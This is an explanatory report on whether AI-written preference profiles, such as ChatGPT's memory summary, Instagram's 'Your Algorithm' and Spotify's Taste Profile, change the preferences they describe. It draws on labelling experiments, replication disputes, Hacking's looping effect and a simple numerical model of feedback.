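# How an AI-written description of a person's preferences may change those preferences

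## What an AI-written preference profile is and what it could change

An AI-written preference profile is a short description, in ordinary sentences, of what a person likes or values. An AI system infers it from the person's behaviour and shows it to them. Online services have stored data on their users' tastes for decades, but mostly as numbers that only software could use. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn such data into prose, and since late 2025 several very large services have shown users these descriptions of themselves.

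A person who reads their profile may learn what the service has inferred about them, and their preferences may also change. Someone who reads that they love jazz might play more of it, say they like it more than before, or lose interest in it. An induced preference change is a change in preference caused by showing the person their profile. Researchers have run few experiments on AI-written profiles, so much of the evidence comes from older work on labels, personality feedback and ratings.

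### Three profiles now in use

OpenAI began to roll out a new memory system for ChatGPT on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026). The older system kept a list of separate facts, many of which users had asked it to store. The new system replaces that list with a connected prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Users can read this profile on a page that OpenAI calls the memory summary.

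According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can also correct the summary by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to correct. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the chatbot refer to the information less often but does not delete the original chat or file. Users can also delete everything the summary shows and switch memory off, which also leaves past chats in place.

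OpenAI says the summary is incomplete and may leave out less relevant details, details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and details from sources that the page does not display individually. The help page gives no criteria for what is unsuitable. So the text a user reads only partly matches the information that shapes the chatbot's answers.

Instagram announced its earlier version, "Your Algorithm", on 10 December 2025 in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). It began with Reels, the app's short videos, and the company extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June. It shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence what they see, based on their activity in the app, as Hutchinson explained in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). Users can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one.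 They cannot use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). They can share their list of interests with friends and followers by publishing it to their Story.

Spotify has for years used the name "Taste Profile" for its internal interpretation of each listener's habits. Listeners could exclude a playlist or a track from it, but they had no text to read. At the SXSW festival in Austin in March 2026, co-chief executive Gustav Söderström announced a version that listeners could see, according to The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026). The company tested it in New Zealand and began offering it to paying adult subscribers in the United States on 23 September, as Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) reported.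 It covers music, podcasts and audiobooks. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* gives the example of a listener who reads that they are starting to explore 1990s alternative rock.

Spotify listeners can correct the profile by writing a note in a box marked "Tell us more", and they can edit or delete the note later. The note is only a request, because the feature cannot enforce rules such as "always show" or "never show", according to its help page, *Taste Profile*.

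These products differ in how much interpretation they add. Instagram's topics can be as simple as "Running" or "Street Style". A Spotify profile may describe a listener as "gravitating toward hip-hop with distinctive influences", which is a claim about how the person's taste is changing as well as what they have played.

### How a system writes a profile

*Textual User Taste*, a paper by Spotify engineers (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail a system that now serves profiles to millions of people.

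1. The service logs behaviour: what a person plays, follows and hides, how often they repeat old favourites or try new things, and at what times of the week they listen.
2. Software selects and condenses. A full listening history would cost too much to process, so the system passes on totals and patterns over several time spans, with titles and genres attached. If the listener has written a note, it travels separately, so that the model can tell a stated wish from an inferred one.
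3. A language model compresses this material into a few passages of text, one each for music, podcasts, audiobooks and "listening rhythms". Its instructions tell it to give priority to recent evidence, to keep lasting preferences, and to avoid sensitive inferences.
4. Filters check the text for, among other things, personal information, guesses about protected attributes such as ethnicity or religion, and what the engineers call "emotional overreach".
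5. The system stores the finished text, shows it to the listener, and also supplies it to other software that makes recommendations. A listener's note takes effect the next time the model writes the profile, since nobody can edit the stored text directly.

ChatGPT's memory works similarly, but uses conversations instead of songs. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many chats and updates what it has written over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Users don't have to ask for this. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports that a research team examined 2,050 individual memory entries and found that the AI had initiated most of them. The entries often held psychological or personal information.

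The compression step matters most for what follows. Suppose a listener picks jazz 60% of the time and the system writes, "You prefer jazz." That is a fair summary, since the listener picks jazz more often than everything else combined, but it omits the percentage and the other 40% of picks. It also turns a record of past picks into a statement about the person. The listener may play jazz at work because it has no lyrics, or because the service kept offering it. The log alone may not show why, and the summary omits that uncertainty.

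Another system could have written something else from the same log, for example "You move between jazz and several other styles." Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that no single correct profile exists against which to check the output. They used language models as judges instead, and over seven versions of the instructions the average score for factual accuracy rose from 7.70 to 8.57 out of ten. The longest version scored best on accuracy and coherence, while a shorter one produced more specific text. What a listener reads about themselves therefore depends partly on engineering choices that have nothing to do with them. (Whether people recognise themselves in the result is a separate matter.)

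A system's description of a person tends to stay stable. The Spotify team regenerated profiles after three days and after seven, with about 95% of the input data unchanged. The new texts were very close in meaning to the old ones, scoring about 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A listener who checks again within a week will probably read much the same description.

### Being read and being used

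A profile can affect a person when they read it or when software uses it to decide what to offer them next. This report is mainly about the effect of reading, but the software's effect is strong enough to make it hard to tell which of the two changed a person's preferences.

Fazelnia and colleagues measured how much a profile helps software. They gave a language model five tracks, one of which the listener had gone on to play, and asked it to rank them. The score is the average of one divided by the played track's position, so a perfect ranker scores 1 and random ordering scores about 0.46. The model scored 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile, and 0.477 with a stranger's profile, hardly better than chance. In a test on search results, the profile alone improved the ranking by 0.9%, compared with 1.7% for the older numerical record of behaviour and 2.2% for both together.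 So the text carries information about the individual, but at Spotify it supplements the older data.

A user's corrections also affect recommendations through the profile, but they do not always work as intended. When the researchers added requests such as "more jazz" to profiles, the share of the top twenty recommendations that fitted the request rose from 56% to 74%. When they added "no electronic music", the recommendations shifted towards electronic music, because the software that converted the text into numbers captured the topic but not the "no".

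Suppose jazz rises from 60% to 70% of the jazz listener's plays in the month after the profile appears. Reading "you prefer jazz" may have changed their taste. Or they may have played what was on the home screen, which now had more jazz, without ever opening the profile. To isolate the effect of reading the profile, researchers have to show it to people while keeping their recommendations the same.

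The products make this harder because they mix the channels. Instagram attaches labels such as "From Running" to recommended posts, so users read part of their profile as the app acts on it. ChatGPT's answers can do the same. In a sample conversation published by OpenAI, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the chatbot advises against the city's open-air food centres on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user reads a description of themselves along with the recommendation, without opening the memory summary.

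### Preferences, reports and why a description might matter

A preference is a disposition to choose or value one thing over another. A report is what a person says about a preference, or the rating they give, when asked. The jazz listener's preference shows in what they pick over many days, while their report is their answer to "How much do you like jazz, from one to ten?" The two usually match, but a person might answer "nine" after reading the profile, when they would have answered "seven" before, without changing how they listen. Picks are also imperfect evidence of a preference, since people can only pick from what is on offer.

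Decades of research on decision-making suggest that many preferences are not fixed, so a written description of a person's preferences could change them. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Slovic, argues from this evidence that people often construct a preference when a question calls for one, rather than reporting one they already had.

The best-known part of that evidence comes from gambles. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

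| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

The two bets pay the same on average. People split about evenly when asked to choose between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, reversing their preference.

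Slovic traces much of this to the way people set prices. They seem to start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and adjust it down too little. This would be an example of anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgment towards it. When people choose, they give more weight to the odds. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that psychologists had run the experiments, but the reversals persisted under their controls. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that only about 10% of reversals came from circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The other 90% arose because people evaluated the options differently when choosing than when pricing.

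These findings may apply only partly to a listener and a profile. The gambles were new to the people who faced them, and hardly anyone has a settled view of what such a bet is worth, whereas someone with twenty years of records at home probably knows what they like. Experience seems to matter in the experiments too, since reversals disappeared in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. On this reasoning, a profile should have the most influence over tastes that are still forming, such as a listener's taste in alternative rock when they have only begun to explore it. The gambling studies also show that people's answers depend on how they are asked, but not that giving an answer has a lasting effect on what they want.

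The word "constructed" is ambiguous. *Values and preferences*, a review article on the term, points out that if it only means "sensitive to context", then all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every judgment. The jazz listener may want jazz at breakfast and something louder at the gym and still have a settled taste. A profile can shape a preference more when the person has no ready answer and must work one out. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest in *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title, that people in that situation may build the preference on the spot from whatever cues are available. A profile's confident description of their taste, written by a system that has logged every song, is one of those cues.

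### What the jazz listener might do next

Suppose the listener reads "You prefer jazz" and the recommendations stay as they were. Existing theories support at least five expectations.

- If people take on such descriptions, the listener comes to see themselves as a jazz person and picks jazz more than 60% of the time, even when nobody is asking.
- If person and description change each other over time, the extra jazz enters the log, the next profile calls the listener a devoted fan, and they respond to that description in turn.
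- If the description pulls only answers, the listener rates jazz higher when asked and goes on picking it 60% of the time.
- If people push back, the listener dislikes being pinned down, or thinks the sentence wrong, and disputes it or plays less jazz.
- If a profile mostly tells people what they already prefer, the listener nods and carries on, and any later rise in jazz would have come without the profile.

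## The view that people take on the description

The first expectation, called identity uptake, is that the jazz listener comes to see themselves as a jazz person and then chooses like one. Psychologists have studied identity uptake since the 1970s by telling people what kind of person they are and recording what they do next. Their experiments suggest that a label can change behaviour, at least for a week or two. However, many of the experiments were small, and most of the labels concerned virtues such as generosity.

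### How a description could become a preference

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1965 that people often have to work out what they like. People usually assume they know this by looking inward. The theory's first postulate, according to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, is that people learn about their own attitudes and feelings partly by observing their own behavior and its circumstances. The second is that when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they have to rely on the same outward evidence as anyone watching them. For example, a listener asked whether they like jazz might think, "I suppose I do, I'm always putting it on."

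Circumstances matter because they can explain a person's behaviour without reference to their character. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness and asked others to sign for nothing. The paid signers were less likely to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to work on a canned food drive. They could attribute their signing to the dollar, so they had little reason to see it as a sign of their character.

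A profile gives its reader this kind of outward evidence, but it already states a conclusion and usually leaves out the circumstances. A listener who plays jazz at work only because it has no lyrics could explain that choice by circumstances, just as the paid signers could, but may not think to do so when reading "You prefer jazz."

Before the description can change a listener's preferences, the listener has to believe that it reflects their own behaviour and find it credible. It then has to change how they see themselves, and they have to treat later choices of music as expressions of that self-image. If any of these steps fails, the description may still be interesting to read, but it won't change their choices in this way.

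Self-perception theory also implies that people should be harder to influence when they have their original attitude clearly in mind, because they infer attitudes from behaviour only when their inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Greenwald (1975) compared it with dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. Dissonance theorists expect more attitude change when the original attitude is clearly in mind, because the inconsistency is harder to ignore. If Bem is right, a listener who has just been thinking about their favourite records when they open the profile should be harder to sway than one who hasn't.

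### Generous donors and tidy children

In *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (1973), Kraut tested the effect of calling people generous or uncharitable. A canvasser in New Haven, Connecticut, went door to door asking householders to donate to the Heart Association. She told a random half of those who gave, "You are a generous person," and added that she wished more people were as charitable. The other half got only a health leaflet. Of those who refused, she described a random half as uncharitable. One to two weeks later, a different canvasser, who did not know what each householder had been told, collected for multiple sclerosis. In all, 153 people met both canvassers.

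| Response to the first canvasser | Label | Average gift to the second canvasser |
|---|---|---|
| Gave | Charitable | $0.70 |
| Gave | None | $0.41 |
| Refused | Uncharitable | $0.23 |
| Refused | None | $0.33 |

Among the first-round donors, 62% of those with the label gave again, compared with 47% of those without it. The "uncharitable" label seemed to lower giving, but that difference was not statistically significant.

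The householders did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to try to please a researcher. But the gap between 62% and 47% fell just short of statistical significance, even though Kraut used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach.

The drop-out rates are more troubling. The second canvasser failed to reach 38% of the donors who had heard the label, but only 17% of those who had not. If everyone he missed would have given nothing, the share giving again would be about 38% with the label and 39% without it, and the average gifts would be roughly 43 and 34 cents. That assumption is harsh, since people can be out for many reasons, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on who was at home.

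Kraut also asked how the label worked. People tend to explain their own actions by the situation (someone was at the door, there was loose change in the hall), while observers explain them by character. A label gives the person the observer's explanation. It may also draw attention to an action the person would otherwise have forgotten. Among householders who heard no label, the first gift barely predicted the second, which suggests that giving once did not make people think of themselves as givers. A music profile could draw attention in the same way, because few people keep count of what they play.

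Praise may instead have put people in a good mood towards charity collectors. In a later telephone survey, people who had heard the "charitable" label remembered the first canvasser as more pleasant, but the labels made no difference to how people remembered the second. That counts against the explanation, though the survey included only 88 people. The second canvasser also asked for used goods for Goodwill, and the labels did not affect those donations. Some householders said they thought of Goodwill as a way to clear out things they no longer needed.

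People may change more when told that they already have a trait than when told that they should have it. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were neat and tidy, told a second group that they should be, and told a third group neither. The first group's tidiness improved considerably more than that of the others. In a second study, second graders told that they were good at maths, or motivated to do well in it, did better than those told that they ought to be.

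Miller and colleagues suggest that "you should be tidy" implies "you are not tidy now", while "you are tidy" doesn't sound like an attempt to persuade. Preference profiles take this second form, as when Spotify writes that a listener is exploring 1990s rock. But the children heard the message repeatedly, at an age when adults strongly influence how they see themselves. The result of the maths study may also have another explanation, because children who received plain rewards for solving problems did well too.

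In 1980, Alice Tybout and Richard Yalch extended the method to adults and voting. They interviewed potential voters and told a randomly chosen group that their answers showed they were above-average citizens who were likely to vote. They told the others that they were about average. The first group was more likely to vote in an election about a week later. These descriptions resemble a profile because people believed they were based on their own answers.

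All these labels described admirable traits. A person who has just been called generous may give to live up to the compliment, but a person who has been called a jazz listener won't disappoint anyone by playing rock. Researchers therefore had to test labels on consumer choices to find out whether they also affect tastes.

### Advertisements as labels

Targeted advertising is the closest commercial parallel to an AI-written profile. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue that an ad can work as a label even if it doesn't describe the person who sees it. People who believe that a company chose the ad because of their online behaviour may wonder what the company concluded about them. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers compare such an ad to a marketer saying "you have sophisticated tastes".

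The researchers ran four studies. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one with 188 college students, who spent ten minutes on the internet, much of it on sites they chose. Everyone then saw the same ad for a fictional restaurant, Eatery 21, which offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. They then showed all the students a discount coupon for the restaurant and asked how likely they would be to buy it.

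Students who thought the ad reflected their browsing were more likely to say that it suggested they had sophisticated food preferences. Summers gave Ohio State University an example of what such a person might think: "I may be more sophisticated than I thought." These students were also more likely to say they would buy the coupon. Since everyone saw the same ad, its design and wording cannot explain the difference. Feeling singled out cannot explain it either, because students who thought the ad was based on their age and gender were no more interested in the coupon than those who heard no explanation. An ad based on someone's browsing seems to describe that person in particular, rather than a group such as young women.

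However, a student might want the coupon because they trust the software to pick a restaurant that would probably suit them. They could trust the recommendation without seeing themselves any differently, so wanting the coupon is not strong evidence of a new self-image.

A study of an environmentally friendly product addresses this problem. Morgan reports in *Behind the label* that people who believed the ad was based on their behaviour saw themselves as having stronger "green" values. They were also more willing to buy the product and wanted to give more to an environmental cause. Their wish to give more is the best evidence that the ad worked through self-image, because seeing oneself as an environmentalist is a reason to donate, while trusting the software's choice of product is not.

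Ads for outdoor products had no effect on people who had no interest in outdoor activities. Summers and colleagues conclude that the label an ad implies must be plausibly connected to what the person has done to have an effect, so the targeting must be at least moderately accurate. An occasional hiker may come to feel outdoorsy, but someone who never leaves the city will probably dismiss the ad as a mistake.

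This condition is less reassuring for profiles than for ads. Advertisers often guess wrong, but a profile summarises a long record of the reader's behaviour, and its makers try hard to get it right. Someone who picks jazz 60% of the time will easily find "You prefer jazz" plausible, and would also find "You are a devoted jazz fan" plausible, even though it goes further than the evidence. If Summers and colleagues are right, a profile can change people most when it exaggerates something true.

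The students in these studies also only said what they would buy, and the people who saw the green ad only said how much they wanted to give. Neither answer shows what they would have chosen a month later. Participants may also have worked out what the researchers expected and gone along with it (a demand effect). Someone who has just heard that an ad for sophisticated food reflects their browsing can probably guess why the next question is about sophistication. The accuracy condition does not rule this out, since people may also find it easier to go along with a label that roughly fits.

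Later researchers used more of a person's history, which brought their work closer to profiles. Megan French (2018) studied women who received a career recommendation based on all their Facebook data. According to *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020), the recommendation influenced how the women saw themselves. French described algorithmic personalisation as "a growing form of feedback about the self".

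Petro then tested whether unflattering ads, such as those for weight-loss products or wrinkle creams, have a similar effect. She divided 120 participants into five groups. Four saw ads that were either personalised or not and either flattering or unflattering, and the fifth saw no ads. She found some support for the claim that unflattering personalised ads can temporarily change how people see themselves, even when the ads don't refer to anything specific they have done. She had expected this to happen because personalised ads make people feel observed, but the data did not support that explanation. With about 24 people per group, the experiment could not have reliably detected a small effect.

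She also cites two interview studies that complicate the accuracy condition. Hautea and colleagues showed people the interests that Google or Facebook had assigned to them. People often assumed that a surprising interest reflected something they had done online, even when they could not remember doing it. Eslami and colleagues found that participants tried to justify interests that were wrong. So an inaccurate description may still seem plausible, because some readers will supply the missing evidence themselves.

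### Does calling someone a voter make them vote?

The main objection to this research is that striking results from small experiments may not hold up in large ones. The best-known example concerns a single word.

In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues published three experiments in which people answered survey questions about a coming election. Some questions used a noun, as in "How important is it to you to be a voter in the upcoming election?" Others used the verb "to vote" instead. The researchers reasoned that the noun presents voting as a way to become a certain kind of person. In the two experiments that checked official records, turnout was 14 and 11 percentage points higher among people whose questions used the noun.

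Those are very large effects. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, point out that a live call from a campaign volunteer raises turnout by about three points. They asked 4,468 people the same questions by telephone before primary elections in three states. People who heard the noun rated voting more positively on seven of the ten questions, but they were no more likely to vote.

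Bryan and two of the original co-authors replied that the test had used the wrong elections. Nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and few people would feel proud to be a voter in a race with one candidate. Gerber's team then ran a second test, in elections for governor in three states and for mayor of Houston, and again reported no effect.

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed the data from that second test. They objected that Gerber's team had used a statistical model with 95 control variables, many of them closely correlated, which made the estimate unstable. Across 270 models that they considered reasonable, the median estimate was a gain of 3.6 points from the noun. In a wider set of models that included only people surveyed one or two days before the election, it was 4.2 points.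 Bryan and colleagues say that they are not impartial. They also identified those two days from the same data in which they then measured the effect, so the larger figure needed to be tested on new data.

In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) surveyed registered voters online the day before the 2016 presidential election, having published their analysis plan in advance. Turnout was 2.6 percentage points lower with the noun, a difference that could be due to chance.

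| Election | Team | People compared | Turnout with "voter" | Turnout with "vote" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, California, 2008 | Bryan | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Governor, New Jersey, 2009 | Bryan | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
| Primaries, three states, 2014 | Gerber | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Governors and Houston mayor, 2015 | Gerber | 3,078 | about 42% | 44% |
| President, seven states, 2016 | Gerber | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% |

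The claim that one word can raise turnout by more than ten points looks wrong. The margin of error in the 2016 test runs from about 6.5 points below zero to 1.3 points above it, which excludes both the original effects of 11 and 14 points and the 3.6 and 4.2 points from the reanalysis. A modest effect in close races remains possible, because in the three most competitive states the noun group's turnout was 0.8 points higher, with a margin of nearly six points either way.

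This does not refute the labelling experiments, because the surveys never told people what they were like. Asking someone how important it is "to be a voter" is a much weaker intervention than telling them that they are a generous person, or that their listening shows they prefer jazz. The dispute matters mainly because the labelling experiments were also small. Kraut's comparison of labelled and unlabelled donors had 99 people and the restaurant study had 188, and the voting effect looked enormous in samples of that size. The true labelling effects are probably smaller than the published ones, possibly much smaller.

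Reminding people of an identity increased donations in two large field tests. Judd Kessler and Katherine Milkman worked with the American Red Cross on fundraising letters, some of which reminded people that they had given before. J-PAL's *Identity in Charitable Giving in the United States* lists 17,061 prospective donors in that test and 41,104 in another, where the letters appealed to people as members of their local community. The letter about past giving resembles a profile in that it told people something true about their own behaviour.

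However, the reminder of past giving worked better on regular donors. If people used the letter to work out what they were like, as Bem's theory suggests, it should have influenced occasional donors most, since they had less reason to be sure already. The letter may instead have reminded regular donors of an identity they already had. A profile that worked the same way would prompt a lifelong jazz fan to listen to more jazz but have little effect on someone who had only begun to explore it.

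## The view that description and person change each other over time

The labelling experiments gave people one description and recorded what they did next. A service that writes profiles keeps recording behaviour and updating the description. If the jazz listener reads "You prefer jazz" and plays more of it, the next profile may describe a keener fan, and the listener may read that too. Effects that hardly matter after one reading could add up over months.

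The philosopher Ian Hacking called this pattern the looping effect. He was describing psychiatric diagnoses and other public categories, and his critics have disagreed with him about what keeps the loop going. The disagreement matters here because a private paragraph about one person's taste in music lacks much of what surrounded Hacking's cases.

### Hacking's looping effect

Researchers in medicine, psychology and the social sciences sort people into kinds and then look for facts about each kind. Hacking (2007) argues in *Kinds of People* that this work can change the people being studied, so that the facts no longer fit them. He calls such people "moving targets".

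Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose it. At first patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, with two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was seventeen. The larger number became part of the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out still more personalities. In 1983 Hacking said confidently that people with multiple personalities would never have their own bars, as gay people did, but in 1991 he visited one.

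Hacking claims that in 1955 nobody understood themselves, or dealt with their family and employer, as a person with multiple personalities, but that by 1985 people could. He does not mean that the patients were pretending.

An earlier book, Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), calls a kind "interactive" if classifying people can change them, and "indifferent" if classifying things does not change them. Quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, behave the same whatever physicists call them. A woman who learns that officials regard her as a "woman refugee" may act accordingly. If the people classified change enough, what experts knew about them is no longer true, and the experts have to revise it. By 2007 Hacking no longer thought that interactive kinds formed a well-defined class, though he still thought that people and classifications interact.

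*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann 2020) summarises Hacking's account of schizophrenia, in which doctors twice revised their description of the condition as patients' reports changed. The doctors who introduced the diagnosis thought that hearing voices was a minor problem, so patients mentioned it freely. About thirty years later, experts found that patients with the diagnosis all reported voices, and made this a major criterion. People then began trying to avoid the diagnosis, so patients stopped reporting voices and doctors gave the symptom less weight. Patients may have heard voices as often as before and only become less willing to say so. Similarly, a profile based on what users type about themselves could mistake a change in what they disclose for a change in their preferences.

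Sociologists had described part of this process before Hacking. In 1948 Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it, as when a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to empty it. Edwin Lemert and Howard Becker helped develop labelling theory, which holds that treating someone as a deviant can push them further into deviance. Laimann points out that labelling theory covers how the label changes the person. Hacking added that the changed person can make the label out of date.

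People sometimes respond to a label by changing so that it fits them less well. *Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2010) describes "self-defeating" cases, such as people who reject the label "child abuser" and change their behaviour until it no longer applies. In Hacking's example from popular taste, "hip" and "square" became common words among the white middle class. People who feared the label "square" then tried hard to seem hip, while those who already were hip gave the word up, and both labels soon fell out of use.

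### Does the person have to know about the label?

Hacking held that looping happens only with people, because only people can become aware of how others classify them. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, replies that classification also changes plants and animals. Growers hide marijuana in attics and wardrobes because the law classifies it as illegal, and this changes how the plants look. Farmers breed from sheep and pigs judged "Best in Show", which changes how later generations look. Cooper accepts that awareness affects only people, but argues that this doesn't make people a fundamentally different sort of thing, just as bacteria aren't fundamentally different because antibiotics affect only them.

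Khalidi uses dogs as an example of feedback between a classification and the things classified. About 15,000 years ago, people began to treat certain wolves as tamer than others and probably bred from the tamest. The wolves knew nothing of the classification, yet their descendants became so different that people needed new names for them, first for dogs and later for breeds. Hacking had objected that this feedback works over many generations instead of within one life, but Khalidi answers that owners also train individual dogs to be tame.

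In a 1986 essay that Khalidi quotes, Hacking also used an example from medicine. Doctors classify the tuberculosis bacterium as harmful and develop a vaccine against it, but "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words." Khalidi replies that words alone rarely change people either, because someone has to pass the label on and treat people according to it. Hacking's own later examples support this. He describes schools that put "hyperactive" children in classrooms with bare walls, curtained windows and a teacher in a plain black dress. The children did not need to hear the word for it to affect them.

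The critics seem to be right that a feedback loop can run without the person being aware of it. A profile can create one through recommendations alone, even if the listener never opens it. So a series of steadily more extreme profiles is not evidence that reading them had any effect.

Cooper also distinguishes two ways ideas can seem to change things. A woman who sees pictures of an ideal figure and loses weight has changed. The first Miss World now looks rather plump and short in an old photograph, but only the viewers' standards have changed. Similarly, the jazz listener may start to play more jazz, or may look at the same 60% and see it as a jazz fan's record. In the second case, they have a new opinion of their taste, but the taste itself may not have changed.

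Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts that labels change people but argues that full loops, in which those changes then alter the label, are much rarer than Hacking suggests. A diagnosis of depression will change how a person feels and acts. But psychiatrists have to revise their idea of depression only if many patients change in the same way, and by enough that the old criteria no longer fit, which often does not happen. Tsou concludes that researchers must look for loops case by case rather than assume them wherever people know their label.

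### When the label describes one person

A profile can easily meet Tsou's condition, which is hard for a diagnosis to meet. A profile describes one person, so it can become out of date when only that person changes. Software can then rewrite it within days, without a committee having to agree on new criteria, so the description will follow the person almost automatically.

The description's effect on the person may be much weaker. Hacking warns against writing as if names had effects by themselves. He lists five things that interact in a loop: the classification, the people classified, institutions, experts, and what passes for knowledge about the kind. Therapists, clinics, a professional society and afternoon talk shows all encouraged patients with multiple personality to understand themselves in that way. When an app describes a listener as a jazz fan, only the app's later song choices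 reinforce the description, though friends may also do so if the listener shares it, as Instagram allows.

The description may also change too little between readings for the reader to notice any escalation. When Spotify's engineers regenerated profiles after a week, the new ones meant nearly the same thing as the old. Most readers would see roughly the same sentence many times, which is closer to the repeated messages about tidiness in the classroom experiment than to a series of increasingly strong claims.

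Repetition could also prevent change, since Laimann notes that some loops stabilise people instead of moving them. Suppose the listener is losing interest in jazz and would soon have moved on to folk, but sticks with jazz because they keep reading "You prefer jazz" in their profile. The profile has then altered the course of their taste, though their listening history shows no change.

### The jazz listener in numbers

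A small calculation can show how the pull of a description and the force of old habits might combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the listener reads their profile once a week, and their share of jazz then changes as follows:

next p = p + k(b − p) − r(p − p0)

Here p is the share of jazz in this week's choices, and p0, the share before the first profile, is 0.6. The profile seems to imply a share of b. The pull, k, is the fraction of the gap between p and b that the listener closes after reading the profile, and r measures how strongly they return to their old habits.

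If the profile gives the listener's actual rate of picking jazz, 60%, then b equals p and nothing changes. But "You prefer jazz" gives no percentage, and the listener might take it to describe someone who always picks jazz, so that b = 1. If k = 0.1, they close a tenth of the 40-point gap in the first week and reach 64%. If old habits have no effect, they reach 67.6% in the second week and 70.8% in the third.

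| Return to old habits (r) | After 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 10 weeks | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 64% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| As strong as the pull (0.1) | 64% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Three times as strong (0.3) | 64% | 68% | 70% | 70% |

The share stops changing where the two forces balance, at (kb + r·p0)/(k + r). With r = 0.1, that is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. The first week is the same in every row, so researchers who stopped after one reading could not tell whether a listener would settle at 70% or eventually listen only to jazz.

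The change in this example comes entirely from putting the record into words. The percentage and the sentence both summarise the same log accurately, but only the sentence changes the listener. A different accurate sentence could have the opposite effect. If the listener reads "You move between jazz and several other styles" and takes it to mean 40% jazz, they drop to 58% jazz in the first week.

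So far only the person has changed, but a loop in Hacking's sense needs the description to change as well. Suppose that the listener takes "You prefer jazz" to mean 75%, and that once their share passes 70%, the system switches to "You are a devoted jazz fan", which they take to mean 95%. With no return to old habits, they pass 70% in the eleventh week and then move toward 95%. With r = 0.1, they settle at 67.5% and never see the stronger sentence. The switch happens only if r is less than half of k. Two listeners with the same log and slightly different habits could therefore end up far apart, one with a modest change and the other in a loop.

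### Why the profile seems to get more accurate

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction", which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, for predictions that change what they predict. They call a predictive model stable if it best fits the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

By analogy, "You prefer jazz" is stable once the listener has settled at choosing jazz 80% of the time, because the system reads the log, finds that they mostly pick jazz, and writes the same sentence again. A description that gave the plain percentage was also stable, at 60%. The same person can fit either description, depending on which one the system showed them, so a description that has stopped changing is not necessarily the one that suited them beforehand.

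Meanwhile the system's predictions become more accurate. A program that always predicts jazz would be right 60% of the time at the start and 80% at the end. The program has learned nothing and the listener has moved towards its prediction, but its makers might think they now understand the listener better.

Even a mistaken profile can gain supporting evidence in this way. Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, imagine a film service that wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction and recommends nothing else. The viewer then watches science fiction because there is little else to pick, and the viewing history comes to match the mistaken profile. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give a similar example in which a lender charges more interest to a customer it considers likely to default,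 and the higher rate makes default more likely.

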